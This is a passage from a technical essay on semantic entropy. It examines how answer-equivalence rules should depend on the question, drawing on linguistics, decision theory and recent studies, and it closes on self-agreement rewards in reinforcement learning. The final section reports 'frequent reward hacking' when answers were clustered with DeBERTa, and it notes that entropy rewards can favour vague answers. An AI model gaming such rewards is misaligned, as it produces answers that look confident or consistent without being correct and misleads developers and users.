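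As he expected, answers were vaguer when players were planning a search, but only by 0.27 bits on average (p < 0.001), or an area about 20% larger, and the two sets of answers overlapped heavily. The difference was much clearer in games where both players could make the same number of moves. The median answer there was 5.50 bits for searches and 4.62 for meetings or particular cards, so the area was nearly twice as large for searches.

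In the other games, one player could make only 40 moves and usually waited in a corner. Potts thinks this is why purpose made less difference there. A partner who expects to find someone in a corner can locate that person from "top right" alone. The study supports the idea that purpose affects specificity. However, Potts labelled the purposes himself from dialogues that included the answers, and seeing the answers may have influenced some of his labels.

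### The same best action

If purpose sets the size of the cells, it would help to have an exact way to get from one to the other. van Rooy uses decision theory. The asker has a set of possible actions, a probability P(w) for each world w, and a utility U(a, w) that measures how good the outcome of action a would be in w. After learning an answer C, the asker expects action a to have the utility

EU(a, C) = Σ P(w|C) U(a, w), over all worlds w

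and chooses the action with the highest value. An answer resolves the decision if some action is at least as good as every other action in every world that the answer leaves possible.

Van Rooy's example is the question "Where do you live?", asked by someone who needs to know only whether to go to Amsterdam or Utrecht. Suppose the most detailed answers distinguish the east and west of each city. "In Amsterdam" is then a partial answer because it leaves two districts open, but it settles the decision just as well as "In Amsterdam West". Merging the cells that call for the same action leaves two cells, one for each city. On Van Rooy's theory, the less specific answer is even better, because the extra detail takes effort to process and doesn't affect the decision.

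A decision-based test counts two answers as matching if they lead to the same best action. The test is transitive if each answer has exactly one best action. If "Paris" and "France" lead to the same action, and "France" and "Lyon" do too, then all three lead to the same action. When actions can tie for best, the test has to compare each answer's full set of best actions to stay transitive.

Ties matter in another of van Rooy's examples. Someone wants an Italian newspaper and can walk to the station or the palace. The question of where the newspaper is sold has three possible answers.

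| Answer | Best actions |
|---|---|
| Only at the station | Station |
| At both | Station, palace |
| Only at the palace | Palace |

If two answers match whenever they share a best action, "at both" matches each of the other two answers, but those two don't match each other. Transitivity fails here in the same way as it does with "France" and the two cities. Requiring matching answers to have the same set of best actions restores transitivity and puts each of the three answers in its own class.

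### Actions that are nearly as good

Requiring exactly the same best action can seem too strict. Suppose an organiser is putting out chairs for a launch, asks how many people will attend, and loses one point for each chair too many or too few. The best action after "500" is to put out 500 chairs, and after "501" it is to put out 501. The two answers therefore don't match, even though the organiser would lose only one point by acting on the wrong one.

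Transitivity also fails if two answers match whenever acting on either one is nearly as good when the other is true. Like the 5% rule, this is a numerical tolerance, but it is measured in utility instead of guests. If the organiser accepts a loss of up to 20 points, "520" matches both "500" and "540", which don't match each other.

A limited set of actions avoids this. Suppose the organiser has to book either a room for 510 people or a more expensive room for 600. They would book the smaller room if the answer is "500" and the larger one if it is "520" or "540". The test is transitive again and gives two classes. It also separates "509" from "511", but now for a good reason, since 511 people won't fit in the smaller room.

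### Hedges and decisions

Hedged answers are a problem for the cells but not for the decision-based test. Read literally, "probably Paris" doesn't rule out any city, so it leaves every cell open and falls into the same class as "I don't know", which is wrong for most purposes. Van Rooy notes that a reply like "Most probably not" can be useful because it changes the probabilities, even though it doesn't count as a partial answer.

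The decision-based test can take those probabilities into account. Suppose a researcher has to choose between the archives in Paris and Lyon. A trip to the right archive is worth 10 points and a trip to the wrong one is worth nothing. Telephoning first guarantees the right archive, but the delay reduces the value to 8 points. If the answer is "Paris", the researcher should go straight there. If the answer is "probably Paris", and that means a probability of 0.7, going straight to Paris is worth 7 points on average, so the researcher should telephone first and the two answers don't match. Without the option to telephone, both answers would send the researcher to Paris and would match. So whether a hedge makes a difference depends on how much is lost by being wrong and what alternatives are available.

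A program that uses cells therefore has to record confidence separately. One that uses the decision-based test needs a probability for each hedge, but models' hedges are often unreliable.

### Limits of the decision-based test

The test can also match answers that contradict each other. If one archive held the records for both Paris and Lyon, the researcher would go there after either answer. Treating the two cities as equivalent is right for planning the trip, but a system for detecting invented facts that used this test would miss that the model had named two incompatible birthplaces. An answer that doesn't address the question could also match. "The archive is closed all year" might settle what the researcher should do without giving the woman's birthplace. Van Rooy suggests requiring an answer to address the question as well as resolve the decision.

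In practice, the larger obstacle is that a program rarely has information about the asker's options and utilities. A 1953 theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which van Rooy applies to questions, partly helps. One question refines another exactly when its answer is at least as valuable on average as the other's for every possible decision, ignoring what it takes to get it. When the asker's purpose is unknown, a more specific answer is therefore safer, provided it is true.

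The theorem doesn't make the finer question a better basis for measuring uncertainty. A model that always names the right country but varies the city is unreliable only for someone who wants the city. When the purpose is unknown, a program can group the same samples once by city and once by country, and report both results. "The samples agree on France but not on the city" is more useful than a single entropy at a level of detail the program had to guess.

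### Questions with several good answers

Some questions don't fit a partition well. For example, naming one shop is usually enough to answer "Where can I buy an Italian newspaper?", and a complete list isn't needed. Likewise, "Africa" and "Asia" are both correct answers to McCabe and colleagues' "Name a continent on Earth" and don't conflict, so variation between them doesn't indicate that a model is uncertain about geography.

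In 2009, Groenendijk and Salvador Mascarenhas tried to extend the theory by giving up transitivity. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they represented a question by the pairs of worlds whose differences don't matter to the people talking. A first world could be paired with a second, and the second with a third, without the first being paired with the third. This improved the treatment of some simple questions but failed for more complex ones.

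For example, suppose exactly two of Ann, Bill and Cara speak French, and someone asks for the name of one person who does. There are three possible worlds, depending on which two speak it. Any two of these worlds have a French speaker in common, so someone who had narrowed the possibilities to those two could name that person. But no one speaks French in all three worlds, so someone who can't rule out any of them can't name anybody. A list of which pairs of worlds share an answer can't show whether all three share one, for much the same reason that verdicts on pairs of answers don't always determine how to group them.

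Researchers responded by developing inquisitive semantics, in which the meaning of a question is given by all the pieces of information that would settle it (*Question meaning = resolution conditions*). These pieces can overlap, so a program can't rely on which ones an answer leaves open. For example, "At the station, and perhaps at the palace too" settles where to buy a newspaper but leaves both places open. The program should instead record the places the answer establishes, here only the station. Matching answers with the same record is still transitive because each answer again has one fixed set.

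For the city question, that record would lose too much, because "France" doesn't establish any city and so would fall into the same class as "I don't know", even though it rules out Berlin. Partition theories, which *Question meaning = resolution conditions* defines as grouping worlds by their complete true answer, are still the better basis for such questions.

### Whose background knowledge?

One objection to question-relative equivalence is that the classes depend on whose knowledge the program uses. Someone who doesn't know that Montmartre is in Paris can't tell that "Montmartre" and "Paris" are equivalent for the city question. Equivalence is still transitive as long as the program uses the same knowledge for every answer, but two programs that use different knowledge can disagree without either making a logical mistake. Ordinary geography seems a reasonable choice for sorting samples,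 even if some users would need to be told where Montmartre is.

Too much background knowledge can also be a problem. If the background already includes the assumption that the woman was born in France, "Berlin" and "Munich" both leave no cells open, so two conflicting answers end up in one class. Under Groenendijk and Stokhof's different rule, people ignore an answer that contradicts what they believe. Both cities would then leave the same cells open as a refusal would, so they would still match each other. The background should therefore include facts that help interpret the answers, such as which country Berlin is in, but not facts about where she was born.

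A similar problem arises if she wasn't born in a city. "On a ship" and "on a farm" both contradict the city question's assumption that she was. They would match for the same reason unless the program added cells for places outside cities.

### Cells without sharp edges

The question "In which part of France was she born?" has no definite set of cells, because nobody can say exactly where the north ends. Potts had the same difficulty with "top" and "middle" on a much smaller map.

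A program can use one set of boundaries and accept that it will misclassify a few answers near them. It can also try many reasonable boundaries and compare the results. If it matches two answers only when they are equivalent under every choice of boundaries, matching stays transitive, because it is transitive under each choice. But this rule can separate nearly all answers. If the program matches answers that are equivalent under at least one choice, transitivity fails. Suppose it sorts attendance figures into bands 30 wide and can start the bands anywhere. "500" and "520" share a band for some starting points, and so do "520" and "540", but "500" and "540" never do. Reporting how the entropy changes with the boundaries would avoid both problems.

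### Details beyond the question

An answer can settle the question and still mislead. *The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2* has an example in which Bart asks whether Sam is happy at his new job and Lisa replies,

*The pragmatics of questions and answers, Part 2* shows that counting the cells (possible answers to the question) that a reply leaves open is too coarse a way to compare answers. In its example, the reply "Yes, and he hasn't been to jail yet" to Bart's question leaves the same cell open as a plain "Yes", but it also suggests that Sam might be heading for jail.

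The extra detail in a sampled answer may be false. Suppose someone asks for the woman's country of birth, and five of ten sampled answers are "Paris, France" while the other five are "Lyon, France". All ten give the same country, so for this question they form one class with an entropy of zero. If the system then replies "Paris, France", the user sees a score that indicates complete agreement, even though half the samples contradict the city.

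The score is correct for the country, but the mistake is showing the user an answer that also names the city, which the score doesn't cover. The system could reply just "France". This is also the better answer by Groenendijk and Stokhof's standard, which favors the less specific of two answers that settle a question equally well. To include the city, the system should also sort the samples by their answers to the city question, which gives an entropy of 0.693.

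## How well do current systems take the question into account?

A system can group "Paris, France" with "Lyon, France" for a question about the country, and separate them for a question about the city, only if its comparison rule depends on the question. Most current systems include the question in the comparison in some form, but their judgments may not change when they should. The evidence so far suggests that including the question helps a little, though the tests could hardly have shown a large effect.

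### Supplying the question

The simplest method is to attach the question to both answers, as Kuhn and colleagues and later Farquhar and colleagues did when they compared answers with the NLI model DeBERTa. In the birthplace example, DeBERTa would compare "In which country was she born? Paris" with "In which country was she born? Lyon". But it would still label whether one text follows from the other, so even a perfect NLI model would separate these answers, although both place her in France.

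Embeddings can include the question too. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (Raveendran, Baskarakurukkal and colleagues, 2026) joins the question to each answer before an off-the-shelf program converts the combined text into an embedding. The researchers point out that an answer such as "London" may be ambiguous without its question.

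Their grouping step, however, leaves little room for the question to matter. Unless all the embeddings are practically identical, the procedure considers only groupings with at least two groups and fewer groups than answers. For "Paris", "France" and "Lyon", that leaves two groups as the only option, whichever question the user asked. The country question needs one group and the city question needs three. Ten differently worded answers that all name Paris would also end up in at least two groups, with an entropy above zero. (The procedure also rejects groups that are too loose, and the limit for this comes from whichever setting best detects wrong answers.)

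A language model can read the question as part of its instructions. Farquhar and colleagues give GPT-3.5 the question and two possible answers, and ask whether the first semantically entails the second. The model must reply "entailment", "contradiction" or "neutral". They don't explain in the prompt how the question should affect the verdict. GPT-3.5 could reason that "Paris" and "Lyon" both give France as the country and reply "entailment", or it could compare the two birthplaces and reply "contradiction", which the literal wording favours.

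Farquhar and colleagues considered LLaMA 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and DeBERTa for judging whether two answers mean the same. They chose GPT-3.5 because its verdicts agreed well with those of human raters and worked well for detecting confabulations. These are sensible reasons, but a model could meet both standards without using the question if the question seldom changes the right verdict.

The prompt for marking answers in the same study gives the question a clearer role. Farquhar and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the proposed answer meant the same as the expected one "[w]ithin the context of the question". For the BSkyB launch date, they treat "1 October 1998" as correct but call the high entropy an error. The day therefore seems to have affected the clustering but not the marking. The wording of the two prompts may partly explain this, although different models did the marking and the clustering.

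In their experiments on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues also had a language model write the questions. They generated six for each factual claim and averaged the entropies. They say that the questions were not always well targeted and that this step was the main source of errors in the procedure. Averaging can also mix levels of detail. If a question about the country has an entropy of 0 and a question about the city has an entropy of 0.693, the average is 0.347, which is not the correct entropy for either question.

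### One grouping for several questions

A language model can sort a whole list of answers at once instead of judging pairs. Lee and colleagues do this to find out which phrase in a question is ambiguous. Their example is "How tall is the tallest building in the city?", which has two ambiguous phrases. A model writes two clarifications of each phrase, making four versions of the question, and another model answers each version several times. A third sorts the answers to all four versions into one set of classes. Sharing the classes makes the versions' entropies comparable, but one level of detail then has to suit every version.

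Suppose we apply the method to "Where was she born?", with one version asking for the country and the other for the city. The model always answers "France" to the first and "Paris" to the second. If these answers form separate classes, the pooled answers have an entropy of 0.693, while each version has an entropy of zero. The method then correctly attributes all the uncertainty to the wording of the question. Merging "France" with "Paris" would hide the ambiguity.

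But if the model answers the country version with "France" half the time and "Paris" the other half, putting these answers in separate classes gives an entropy of 0.693, even though both identify the same country. The grouping that reveals an ambiguous question can therefore exaggerate the uncertainty that remains after the question is clarified.

### A comparison with human groupings

McCabe and colleagues compared several grouping methods with how one human annotator grouped GPT-4o-mini's answers to their 131 questions. GPT-4-turbo wrote the questions, each of which has several possible correct answers.

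GPT-4o-mini also judged the answers, using Farquhar and colleagues' entailment prompt, which includes the question. A newer version of DeBERTa judged them without the question. The remaining methods grouped embeddings of the answers alone by distance. DBSCAN, used in two rows of the table below, links answers whose embeddings lie within a chosen radius of each other.

Pairwise agreement in the table is the share of answer pairs for which the program and the annotator agreed on whether the two answers belonged together. Normalised mutual information (NMI) measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much information one grouping gives about the other.

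| Method | Question included? | Agreement, several classes | NMI, several classes | Agreement, one class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Yes | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| DeBERTa | No | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.05 | No | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| DBSCAN, radius 0.15 | No | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.76 |

"Several classes" and "one class" refer to the annotator's groups. McCabe and colleagues conclude that DeBERTa without the question did about as well as the language model, and they used it for the rest of their study because it costs less.

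The averages hide a difference between the two judges on questions where the annotator found only one class: GPT-4o-mini wrongly split the answers on fewer questions than DeBERTa, but it separated more of the pairs when it did. On these questions, NMI is by convention 1 if the program also found one class and 0 if it found more. It averaged 0.71 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.61 for DeBERTa, so GPT-4o-mini kept all the answers together on about 71% of the questions and DeBERTa on about 61%. Yet GPT-4o-mini separated more pairs overall. On the questions where it split the answers, it must have separated about 69% of the pairs, compared with about 28% for DeBERTa.

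The two judges differ in size and training as well as in whether they saw the question, so comparing them can't establish that leaving out the question has little effect. A larger model's strengths or weaknesses could mask that effect. A cleaner test would compare a single judge's verdicts on the same answers with and without the question.

The judges also had few chances to show that they took the question into account. McCabe and colleagues' prompt for GPT-4-turbo used "Name a continent on Earth" as an example. "Africa" and "Asia" are different answers to that question and would be to almost any other. They designed the questions to be answered in a word or a few words, and each question specifies the kind of thing to name, so most answers to a question should have the same level of detail.

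A few questions could have better tested whether the grouping of answers depends on the asker's purpose. One asks for a piece of classical music by Beethoven. "Ode to Joy" is part of the Ninth Symphony, so someone who wants the title of a whole work might treat the two answers as the same, while someone choosing music for a choir might not. But each set of answers comes with only one question, so the annotator never had to group the same answers differently for a different purpose. A judge that ignored the question could therefore have matched all the annotator's groupings.

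### What do general-purpose comparisons miss?

In *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) argue that researchers have put too much effort into uncertainty formulas and too little into comparing answers. Most methods borrow a comparison program built for another task. Hoche et al. ran four tests, each on 1,000 pairs, to show how these programs fail.

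| Pairs compared | Comparison program | Average similarity | Desired similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correct answer and a version with only the key fact changed | General text embeddings | 0.91 | Low |
| Contradictory answers that end in the same words | A language model's internal representations | 0.87 | Low |
| Short and long correct answers | NLI model | 0.29 | High |
| A correct sentence and the bare reference answer | NLI model | 0.27 | High |

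The embedding results fit how embeddings work. "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid" share a topic and most of their words, which a general similarity measure weights heavily. The internal representations come from a model trained to predict the next word, so a shared ending such as "is the capital" can outweigh the different city.

But a score of 0.91 is a problem only if answers that mean the same don't score clearly higher. If paraphrases average 0.98, a threshold of 0.95 could still separate most of the contradictions. McCabe and colleagues' results suggest that a strict threshold can work. A DBSCAN radius of 0.05 links two answers directly only if their similarity is at least 0.95, and with that setting embeddings did almost as well as the language model. They did much worse with a radius of 0.15. (The two studies used different answers and possibly different embeddings,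 so the thresholds may not transfer.)

The low NLI scores are harder to interpret. Hoche and colleagues illustrate them with "It is Paris" and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris", which clearly match as answers to a question about the capital. However, they chose pairs with very different lengths, and a longer answer often adds a fact. If one correct answer gives the year and another gives the full date, a low score is accurate because the year doesn't entail the date. Some of the low scores may therefore be correct under the strict rule, even though that rule is wrong for many questions.

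How they supplied the question may also have mattered. They describe attaching it to each answer, but their formula attaches it to only one answer in each pair. If the experiments followed the formula, the NLI model sometimes had to decide whether a sentence entailed the bare word "Paris", which isn't a statement.

### Training an encoder on right and wrong answers

Hoche and colleagues' remedy is an encoder, a model that turns text into an embedding, trained to compare answers to a particular question.

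1. Llama-3.1-8B answers questions from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries, several times each.
2. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, marks each answer as correct or incorrect by comparing it with the reference.
3. The researchers form sets of three answers to the same question: a correct answer, another correct answer and an incorrect one.
4. The encoder reads the question together with one answer and produces an embedding. The similarity s of two answers is the inner product of their embeddings, which have been scaled to length 1.
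5. Training adjusts the encoder to reduce this loss:

loss = max(0, s(correct, incorrect) − s(correct, other correct) + 0.2)

If the two correct answers have a similarity of 0.9 and the correct and incorrect answers have a similarity of 0.8, the loss is 0.1. It falls to zero if the second similarity is 0.7 or less. The pairs come from the marks, so nobody has to label which answers mean the same.

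The incorrect answers need to come from the same question. For a score based on the eigenvalues of the similarity matrix, AUROC averaged over 18 combinations of model and question set was 0.759 with incorrect answers to the same question and 0.705 with answers to other questions. With no contrasting answers it was 0.650, lower than the 0.679 of an untrained encoder. A wrong answer to the same question often differs from a correct one only in the key fact, whereas an answer to another question usually has a different topic, so the encoder can separate it without using that fact.

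The encoder also needs much less computation than NLI. It runs once per answer, so 20 answers take 20 runs, while NLI takes 380 to compare every pair in both directions. In the experiments, comparing the answers to a question took 0.03–0.04 seconds with the encoder and 1.1–1.2 seconds with NLI.

The researchers then put the encoder into existing methods without changing the formulas. They used three text models and three models that also take images, each with three question sets. None of the six had produced the training answers. The table gives average AUROC for detecting wrong answers.

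| Method | Original comparison | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, using probabilities | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Semantic entropy, using counts | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Kernel Language Entropy, heat kernel | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Eigenvalue score | 0.679 | 0.759 |

The encoder improved 120 of 126 results across seven methods and 18 combinations. The best original method averaged 0.68, and the best version with the encoder averaged 0.76. Changing the comparison raised semantic entropy's score by 0.116, while the four methods that use the encoder differ by only 0.035. This supports the researchers' claim that the comparison matters more than the formula.

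The baseline was unusually low, though. Semantic entropy scored 0.577 on TriviaQA and, slightly worse than random guessing, 0.488 on WebQuestions. Farquhar and colleagues reported an average of 0.790 in their own experiments, with different models and mostly different questions. They also used GPT-3.5 to compare sentence-length answers, while Hoche and colleagues' baseline used an NLI model. The experiment shows that the encoder is better than that NLI model for this purpose, but not that it is better than a strong language model that reads the question.

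Turning the similarities into classes also means that transitivity can fail again. For semantic entropy, two answers match if their similarity is above 0.5. If "France" has a similarity of 0.75 to both "Paris" and "Lyon", the similarity between "Paris" and "Lyon" can be as low as 0.125, in which case both match "France" but not each other.

### How much does the question add?

To isolate the effect of the question, Hoche and colleagues also retrained the encoder on the answers alone and measured the eigenvalue score again. Average AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.742, and it fell in all 18 combinations of model and question set.

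The effect is consistent but small. Training raised the encoder's score by 0.080, from a baseline of 0.679, and about four-fifths of that gain remained without the question. The gain seems to have come more from training the encoder to focus on the key fact in an answer than from using the question to identify that fact.

The form of the answers probably explains part of this. A full sentence such as "BSkyB's digital service was launched on 1 October 1998" repeats most of the question, so adding the question supplies little new information. The sentence doesn't show whether the user wanted the day or only the year, but ordinary question sets rarely test that because they contain only one question about each fact, at one level of detail.

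AUROC is also an indirect measure of whether the groups fit the question, because it measures whether uncertain answers tend to be wrong. An encoder could put "Paris" and "Lyon" in the wrong groups for every country question, and its AUROC would barely fall if few questions produced such answers.

### Are all correct answers equivalent?

Hoche and colleagues state that their main assumption is that all correct answers to a question belong to the same class. This is often reasonable, and it can teach the encoder the level of detail that a question requires. For "In which country was she born?", a marker would probably accept both "France" and "Paris, France", so the encoder learns to put them together. But for "In which city was she born?", a strict marker would reject "France", so the encoder learns to separate it from "Paris".

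The assumption is less reliable when the question doesn't specify a level of detail. Suppose the question is "Where was she born?", the reference is "Paris" and the marker accepts "France" as correct but vague. "France" and "Paris" then become a matching pair, while "France" and "Lyon" become a contrasting pair. If she had been born in Lyon, the same marker would reverse those labels, even though the meanings of the answers wouldn't have changed. The encoder is supposed to learn whether two answers agree, but here its training labels depend on which of them is true.

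Over many questions, these labels could train the encoder to treat a vague answer as generally matching a more specific one. It would then behave like the relaxed rule and discard differences in specificity that might reflect a lack of knowledge. Such cases may be fairly common. In Yona and colleagues' results for PaLM 2-L with greedy decoding, about one in ten of the answers that were correct at some level were less specific than the best answer. The share for Llama-3.1-8B on NQ-Open could be quite different, and it also depends on how lenient the marker was.

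Questions with several right answers are a clearer exception. "Africa" and "Asia" are both correct replies to "Name a continent on Earth", so this kind of training would label them as equivalent. That might even help with detecting errors, because variation between correct answers isn't a sign of a mistake, but the two answers still don't mean the same thing.

The encoder may also learn to recognise true answers instead of matching ones. Training pulls correct answers together but never pulls two incorrect answers together, even when they mean the same thing. An encoder that placed plausible answers close together and spread out implausible ones would detect errors well. Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder is never given the marks and learns only from similarities between answers. They check this with "The capital of France is Madrid" and "Madrid is the capital of France", which get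 a similarity of 0.980. The same two sentences with Paris in place of Madrid get 0.975.

That is encouraging, but these sentences use almost the same words, and one example can't show how the encoder treats false answers in general. It also doesn't test specificity. A more informative test would compare "Paris" and "France" as answers to a country question and then to a city question, for women born in Paris and for women born elsewhere.

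### Instructions for a particular subject

A designer can also specify the level of detail in the instructions. For factual questions, one rule is to group answers that name the same entity or fact. This correctly groups "Paris" with "the French capital". But Paris and France are different entities, so a model that followed the rule literally would separate them even when the question asks for the country. The rule works only if "fact" means the fact the user asked for.

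Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, wrote more detailed instructions for medicine. They were studying whether mentions of a patient's sexual orientation or religion affect a model's accuracy and confidence. For part of the study, they turned multiple-choice exam questions into open ones and told GPT-5-mini to group answers that expressed the same clinical idea, such as the same diagnosis, mechanism, or drug or drug class, even if the answers differed in level of detail.

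The rule suits some questions. If an examiner wants to know which type of antibiotic to give, "ceftriaxone" and "a third-generation cephalosporin" may be equally good answers, since ceftriaxone belongs to that class. But the drugs in a class aren't always interchangeable. Doctors avoid giving ceftriaxone to newborns with jaundice, but they can use cefotaxime, another third-generation cephalosporin.

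The instructions don't settle whether ceftriaxone and cefotaxime belong in the same group. Under one guideline, answers go together if they recommend the same drug class. Under another, answers that recommend different drugs are separated. Ceftriaxone and cefotaxime are different drugs in the same class, so the grouping depends on which guideline GPT-5-mini prioritizes.

The way the grouping model sorts answers can change the entropy a great deal. Suppose four of ten answers are "ceftriaxone", four are "cefotaxime" and two are "a third-generation cephalosporin". Grouping them by class gives an entropy of zero, while separating the two drugs and the general answer gives 1.05. A system that passes uncertain cases to a doctor might therefore pass this one on or keep it, depending on how the model grouped the answers.

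Testoni and Calixto describe grouping open answers as "inherently underdetermined", because several groupings can be valid at different levels of abstraction. In their view, semantic entropy needs only a reasonable grouping, not a uniquely correct one. That is a fair defence for a study that compares the same question with and without a mention of the patient's religion. If the grouping is equally coarse for both versions, much of the error should affect them alike. The defence is weaker if a hospital uses the entropy itself to decide when a doctor should step in.

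They also inspected 50 of the groups to verify that the answers in each were similar. This can reveal answers that GPT-5-mini wrongly grouped together, but not equivalent answers that it wrongly put in different groups.

Marking depends on the groups too. The researchers took one answer at random from each group, had GPT-5-mini mark it, and gave the whole group that mark. If a group contains both ceftriaxone and cefotaxime and only ceftriaxone is correct, the random choice can determine whether the whole group is marked right or wrong. The marking instructions allow a drug class to match a particular drug, so marking may miss groups that are too coarse.

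### How far do people agree about equivalence?

If people disagree about which answers match, a program can't agree with all of them. Testoni and Calixto had an intensive care clinician check some of the model's marks, and the clinician agreed with 89% of them. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was 0.78, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the answers.

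This is good agreement about whether answers are correct, which is different from agreement about how to group them. Two people can both mark "ceftriaxone" and "a third-generation cephalosporin" as correct but disagree about whether they are the same answer. McCabe and colleagues collected human groupings, but from only one annotator, so they couldn't measure how often a second annotator would have made the same groups.

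*Tomayto, Tomahto* (Bulian et al., 2022) studied human judgements of answer equivalence more directly, using a definition that takes the question into account. A candidate answer is equivalent to a reference if it leaves out none of the reference's relevant information and adds nothing misleading or excessive. The definition can treat the two answers differently because the reference is trusted. For example, "1 October 1998" could pass when the reference is "1998", but "1998" could fail if the two were swapped. This is useful for marking, but a set of sampled answers has no trusted reference, so agreement under this definition wouldn't measure how well people agree on how to group them.

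A high overall agreement rate could also hide disagreement about specificity. Suppose 10% of pairs differ only in specificity. If two people agree on half of those and on 97% of the rest, they agree on 92% of all pairs. They agree about specificity no more often than if each had tossed a coin, but the overall rate makes their standard look reliable.

### What would a better test contain?

A test of whether a system uses the question has to keep each pair of answers fixed and change the question. The two answers should mean the same under one question but not under another.

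| Answers | Question for which they match | Question for which they differ |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" and "Lyon" | In which country was she born? | In which city was she born? |
| "1 October 1998" and "1998" | In which year did the service launch? | On what date did the service launch? |
| "Elmer Rice" and "an American playwright" | What nationality was the author? | Who was the author? |
| "Ceftriaxone" and "cefotaxime" | Which class of antibiotic should she have? | Which antibiotic should she have? |

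A judge that ignores the question gives the same verdict both times, so it gets one of each pair of verdicts right and scores 50%. It can score far higher on an ordinary question set. If the question makes a difference for only 5% of answer pairs, and the judge gets half of those right and makes no other mistakes, it scores 97.5%.

The test would also need controls. "Paris" and "It's Paris" should match under both birthplace questions, or a judge could score well by being lenient about countries and strict about cities. "Paris" and "Berlin" should differ under both. Sets of three or more answers would show whether the verdicts are transitive. The test should include both famous and obscure places, because a judge that separates a village from its county may have misunderstood the question or may not know where the village is.

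Several people should label each case, and one of the labels should be that the question doesn't specify a level of detail. That may be the best label when the answers to "Where was she born?" are "Paris" and "France". In a second round, the labelers could also be told the user's purpose, such as finding a birth certificate or counting Nobel laureates by country, to see whether they then agree.

Existing data sets contain parts of such a test. Yona and colleagues' GRANOLA-EQ has answers at several levels of detail but only one question for each fact. Kovatchev's collection labels specificity and entailment separately, but for pairs of texts rather than for answers to varying questions. AmbigQA, which Lee and colleagues use to test ambiguity detection, pairs ambiguous questions with clearer versions. But those versions usually have different answers, so they don't show whether the same two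 answers should match under one version and differ under another.

GRANOLA-EQ would be the easiest to extend. Its template "Where was [X] born?" could become separate questions about the town, the county and the country, each paired with the existing answers. People would still have to check the labels, and the result would cover mostly places, dates and kinds of things. None of the comparison rules that McCabe and colleagues or Hoche and colleagues examined has been tested with even that much variation in the question.

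## What happens when a model is trained to agree with itself?

A comparison rule that ignores the question can make an uncertainty score misleading, but the score alone doesn't change the model. Some researchers now also use agreement among a model's answers as a reward in training. The comparison rule then helps determine which answers the model gives in future, so a rule that too readily counts vague answers as agreeing with others could make the model vaguer.

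### From majority vote to reward

In reinforcement learning, a program samples answers from a model, gives each one a numerical reward, and adjusts the model to make high-reward answers more likely. The reward often comes from checking answers against known solutions. When nobody has the solutions, the reward can come from agreement among the model's own answers, because the answers a model gives most consistently tend to be right more often.

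In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this training on mathematics. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem, and they treated the most common final answer as correct. A solution earned a reward of 1 if it reached that answer and 0 if it didn't.

In *Right Question is Already Half the Answer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) used meaning classes instead so that their method, Entropy Minimized Policy Optimization (EMPO), would also work on free-form answers.

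1. The model answers a question several times, 7 times for mathematics and 12 for other subjects.
2. A program sorts the final answers into meaning classes and ignores the reasoning that led to them. It matches mathematical answers with fixed text patterns. For other subjects, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters judges whether two answers are equivalent. The sorting is greedy, as in Kuhn and colleagues' method.
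3. The program calculates the semantic entropy and skips the question if the result is above an upper limit or below a lower one.
4. Each answer's reward is the share of the samples in its class.
5. The program subtracts the average reward for the question and divides by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

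The average reward is the sum of (n/N)² over all the classes, where n is the number of answers in a class and N is the total number of answers. It is highest, at 1, when every answer is in the same class, and the entropy is then zero.

The two limits in step 3 are meant to prevent degenerate solutions. Above the upper limit, the answers are too scattered for the largest class to be informative. Below the lower limit, the model is already consistent, and more training could make it overconfident. Neither limit corrects a wrong consensus. If the model gives the same wrong answer every time, the program skips the question and leaves the error uncorrected.

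With this reward, the average score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model specialised in mathematics, rose from 30.7% to 48.1% on five sets of problems. Training with known answers raised it to 46.8%. On MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, the general 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 32.1% to 50.1% with this reward and to 54.5% with known answers. Part of the MMLU-Pro gain may come from learning how to present an answer, since the model scored 46.8% before this training when its prompt included five worked examples.

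The quality of the comparisons mattered a great deal. When Zhang and colleagues sorted free-form answers with the NLI model DeBERTa, they saw "frequent reward hacking", meaning that the model being trained found ways to earn reward without getting better at the task. They then switched to the 1.5-billion-parameter judge. They describe the matching as mutual entailment, but their printed code runs the judge only once per pair, with one answer presented as the "ground truth" and the other as a student's attempt. A marker may well accept "Paris" when the correct answer is "France", but not "France" when the correct answer is "Paris", so the verdict could depend on which answer came first.

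### Rewarding searches that reduce uncertainty

Hu and colleagues, whose model searches for documents before answering, start from the related idea that a useful search should leave the model less uncertain. The value of a search could then be the semantic entropy without the documents minus the semantic entropy with them.

Suppose the model answers "Paris" and "Lyon" equally often before a search, and Paris is correct. The next table compares this entropy reward with the one Hu and colleagues use, the change in the log probability of the correct class.

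| Answers after the search | Reduction in entropy | Change in log-probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" 90%, "Lyon" 10% | 0.368 | 0.588 |
| "Paris" 10%, "Lyon" 90% | 0.368 | −1.609 |
| "France" every time | 0.693 | Falls without limit |

The entropy reward is the same whether the documents point the model to the right city or the wrong one, and it is highest when the model stops naming a city. Hu and colleagues recognise that this can reward wrong answers, so they reward the correct class instead, which requires a reference answer for every training question. They also give 1 point for a final answer that exactly matches the reference, and add 0.6 times the average search reward.

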